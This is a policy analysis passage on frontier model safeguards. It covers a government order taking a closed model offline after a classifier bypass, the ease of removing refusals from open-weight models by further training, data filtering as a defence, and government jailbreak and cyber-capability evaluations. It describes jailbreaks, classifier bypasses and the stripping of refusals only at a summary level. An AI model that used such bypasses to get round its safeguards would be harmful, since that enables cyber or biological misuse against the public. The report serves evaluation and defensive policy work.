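An agreed severity scale would have helped only partly. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's finding the lowest rating on its later draft scale, because weaker models could do the same. An official who thought the bypass unlocked all of Fable 5's cyber abilities would have rated it near the top. The scale would have narrowed their disagreement to the factual question of what else the bypass could unlock, which someone would still have had to test.

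Nobody involved was well placed to run a test both sides would trust. Anthropic was judging its own product, Amazon was a major investor in it, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. AISI had already tested the model and was independent of that department, but American officials might not have accepted a foreign institute's verdict on US national security. A standing panel of outside experts with security clearances, chosen before any dispute, could have compared the models within days.

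The government also never published its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon after the shutdown that the order, the reasons for it and its legal basis were secret. The public learned the order's wording from copies that journalists obtained. The Pentagon dispute made this secrecy more damaging, because some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out.

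Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would be enough to lift the order. Officials could have answered all three questions in general terms without revealing how the bypass worked.

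The most practical gap was the lack of any step between leaving both models online and shutting both down. As written, the order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to enforce that distinction. Lutnick's first letter could have included the exemption he granted on 26 June for named organisations and their foreign staff. Defenders would then have kept access to Mythos 5 during the two weeks in between.

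Fable 5 was harder to restrict partially. Anthropic already had a system for sending cyber requests to a weaker model, and could have widened it to cover all programming while it repaired the classifier. Fable 5 would then have stayed available for writing, translation and other work. But the system relied on classifiers to recognise which requests to divert, and Amazon had already got past a classifier. Anthropic could have limited this risk by suspending new accounts and offering the model only to established business customers, though this would have cut off most of the public. Even that would probably have taken longer than 90 minutes to set up, so a developer would need to build and test a restricted mode like this before launch.

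## Models whose weights are public

The US government could force Fable 5 offline because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. An open-weight model cannot be taken offline in this way, because its developer publishes the parameters, also called weights, and anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it.

### What remains of the safeguards

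Refusal training is the only layer of a closed model's protection that remains when people can download the weights. If someone runs the model privately, the developer can't ban their account or review their conversations, and they can leave out the classifiers. A company that hosts the model for customers can add its own filters, but an attacker can avoid that company. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that this loss of control is permanent. If a developer discovers a dangerous weakness after release, it can publish a better version but can't recall the old one.

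Refusal training is also easy to undo, because it only adjusts the parameters, which further training can adjust again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers could consistently defeat earlier attempts at lasting protection within several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment.

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, Anthropic altered the model to weaken its refusals, which took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests across three public test sets. Its science scores did not fall, and some of its cyber scores fell by only a few percent.

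FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would cost over $14,200, and Anthropic could repair its classifier after someone found one. But nobody can repair an altered copy of GLM-5.3, and whoever has the copy can share it.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these results. But outsiders can check them more easily than most of Anthropic's claims about its own safeguards, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

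Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe these controls as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only those copies of the model whose operators choose to use them.

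### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains access only to knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues, including AISI researchers, therefore tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material related to biological weapons.

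The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list and approved about 92% of the documents because they contained too few of those words. A small classifier then read the rest and separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. For the main phase of training, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, about one in twelve, from the data for all the filtered models. For the final phase, they used the classifier to restore nearly half of the flagged documents for one version, but left them all out for the strictest version.

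O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model assessed each answer separately. On that harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

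The filtered models did no worse on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. That is encouraging, but these tests measure abilities outside biology. A model for biologists might lose more from such a broad filter.

The filtered models still resisted learning the missing material when the researchers trained them for up to 10,000 further steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Protections added to already trained models failed more than ten times sooner. Some of those also failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company could remove them by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Training on Wikipedia text did not undo the protection in the filtered models.

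However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used in the original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The result shows that filtering protects a small model against an attack that uses little computing power. A state or a well-funded company could use far more.

Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. They note that anyone who can search for such a passage can also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when an agent can collect and combine hundreds of papers.

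A second protection, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, made the filtered models much less able to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers also taught models false information about biological threats, which often raised their scores instead of lowering them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that filtering would work less well for cyberattacks. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai says this ability developed faster than expected as the company scaled up that training. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超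 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Filtering the original training text would not have prevented the later improvement. A developer also could not easily remove the underlying skill, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix software. Some dangerous biology depends more on specific facts, which are easier to leave out of the training text.

### Testing models without the developer's help

AISI and CAISI can test an open-weight model as soon as it is public. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. The developer can't refuse or quietly change the model during the test. But testing usually begins too late to fix anything, and the testers have nobody to explain how the model works.

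CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government considered it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once.

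CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They first published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. This shows that an assessment can come before an open release if the developer first offers the model as a service.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the fullest test of safeguards. CAISI sent the model 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also gave the model ten longer exploit-writing tasks and a set of sensitive biology questions. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models similarly a year earlier, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

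| Model and date of assessment | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Exploit writing and simulated attacks | Safeguards prevented neither |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Exploit writing over many steps | Never refused |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than the US models but fewer than other Chinese models |
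| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for US models |

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a malicious purpose, and few attackers need to state one. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested the model without removing the refusals.

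CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on, and the Chinese ones without any added protection. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face, but it is a poor measure of how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because only the American models had an extra layer of protection.

Between the two DeepSeek and GLM reports, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, which covered only ability and cost.

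The way officials present these evaluations weakens the evaluations' authority. Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the 2025 report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with whether the models help attackers.

Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* notes that the claim about DeepSeek's higher costs rests on a comparison with one small American model, GPT-5-mini, which CAISI chose because its performance was similar. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. Publishing that result suggests that the centre does not release only findings that suit its minister.

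The choice of what to publish is a bigger problem. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, even though its model assessments were halted in June, according to Transformer. The public can therefore read about weaknesses in Chinese models but not CAISI's findings on new American ones.

### How long hardening a closed model buys

Hardening a closed model does little to stop attackers once they can get the same help from an open one. UK AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up in cyberattacks by identifying which older closed models performed about as well as two leading open ones. It used 70 tasks that each tested a narrow skill, and simulated networks that the models had to break into.

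GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks, and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

The estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. UK AISI found a gap of five months on its narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI found one of eight months across five fields. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some private, so its figure is the hardest for a developer to influence, but it isn't specific to hacking.

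UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap on this test was therefore roughly four months, although GLM-5.3 still trailed newer American models in Irregular's tests.

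The case for hardening is that it gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every three months. Then 10% of the flaws would remain after ten months, 20% after seven, and 40% after four. On these invented numbers, attackers would have four times as many flaws to exploit if they got such a model after four months instead of ten.

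The delay helps only defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime. A safeguard that also blocks a hospital's security team reduces that benefit. Trusted access is meant to prevent this, but it favours organisations that can pass the vetting.

Z.ai, by contrast, argues that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and developers of open-source software rather than controlled by a few companies, according to Baptista and Chen. Attackers who are blocked can switch to an open model, often at a lower price. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model got much less far. Lawful users may be less able to switch, for example because their employer forbids Chinese models.

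This argument is weakest for capabilities that only the newest closed models have. In July, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. Blocking such work in a closed model therefore denied attackers a capability they could not get by downloading a model. By September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits on the same benchmark, so some of that protection lasted only a couple of months.

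A block that protects people when a model is new can mainly burden lawful users half a year later, so developers should review their blocks whenever a stronger open model appears.

UK AISI's figures cover only cyberattacks, and a similar delay might help less in biology, where a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop than a software fix. Filtering the training data is more promising there, but the developer has to do it before training begins, when nobody can yet test how dangerous the finished model would be.
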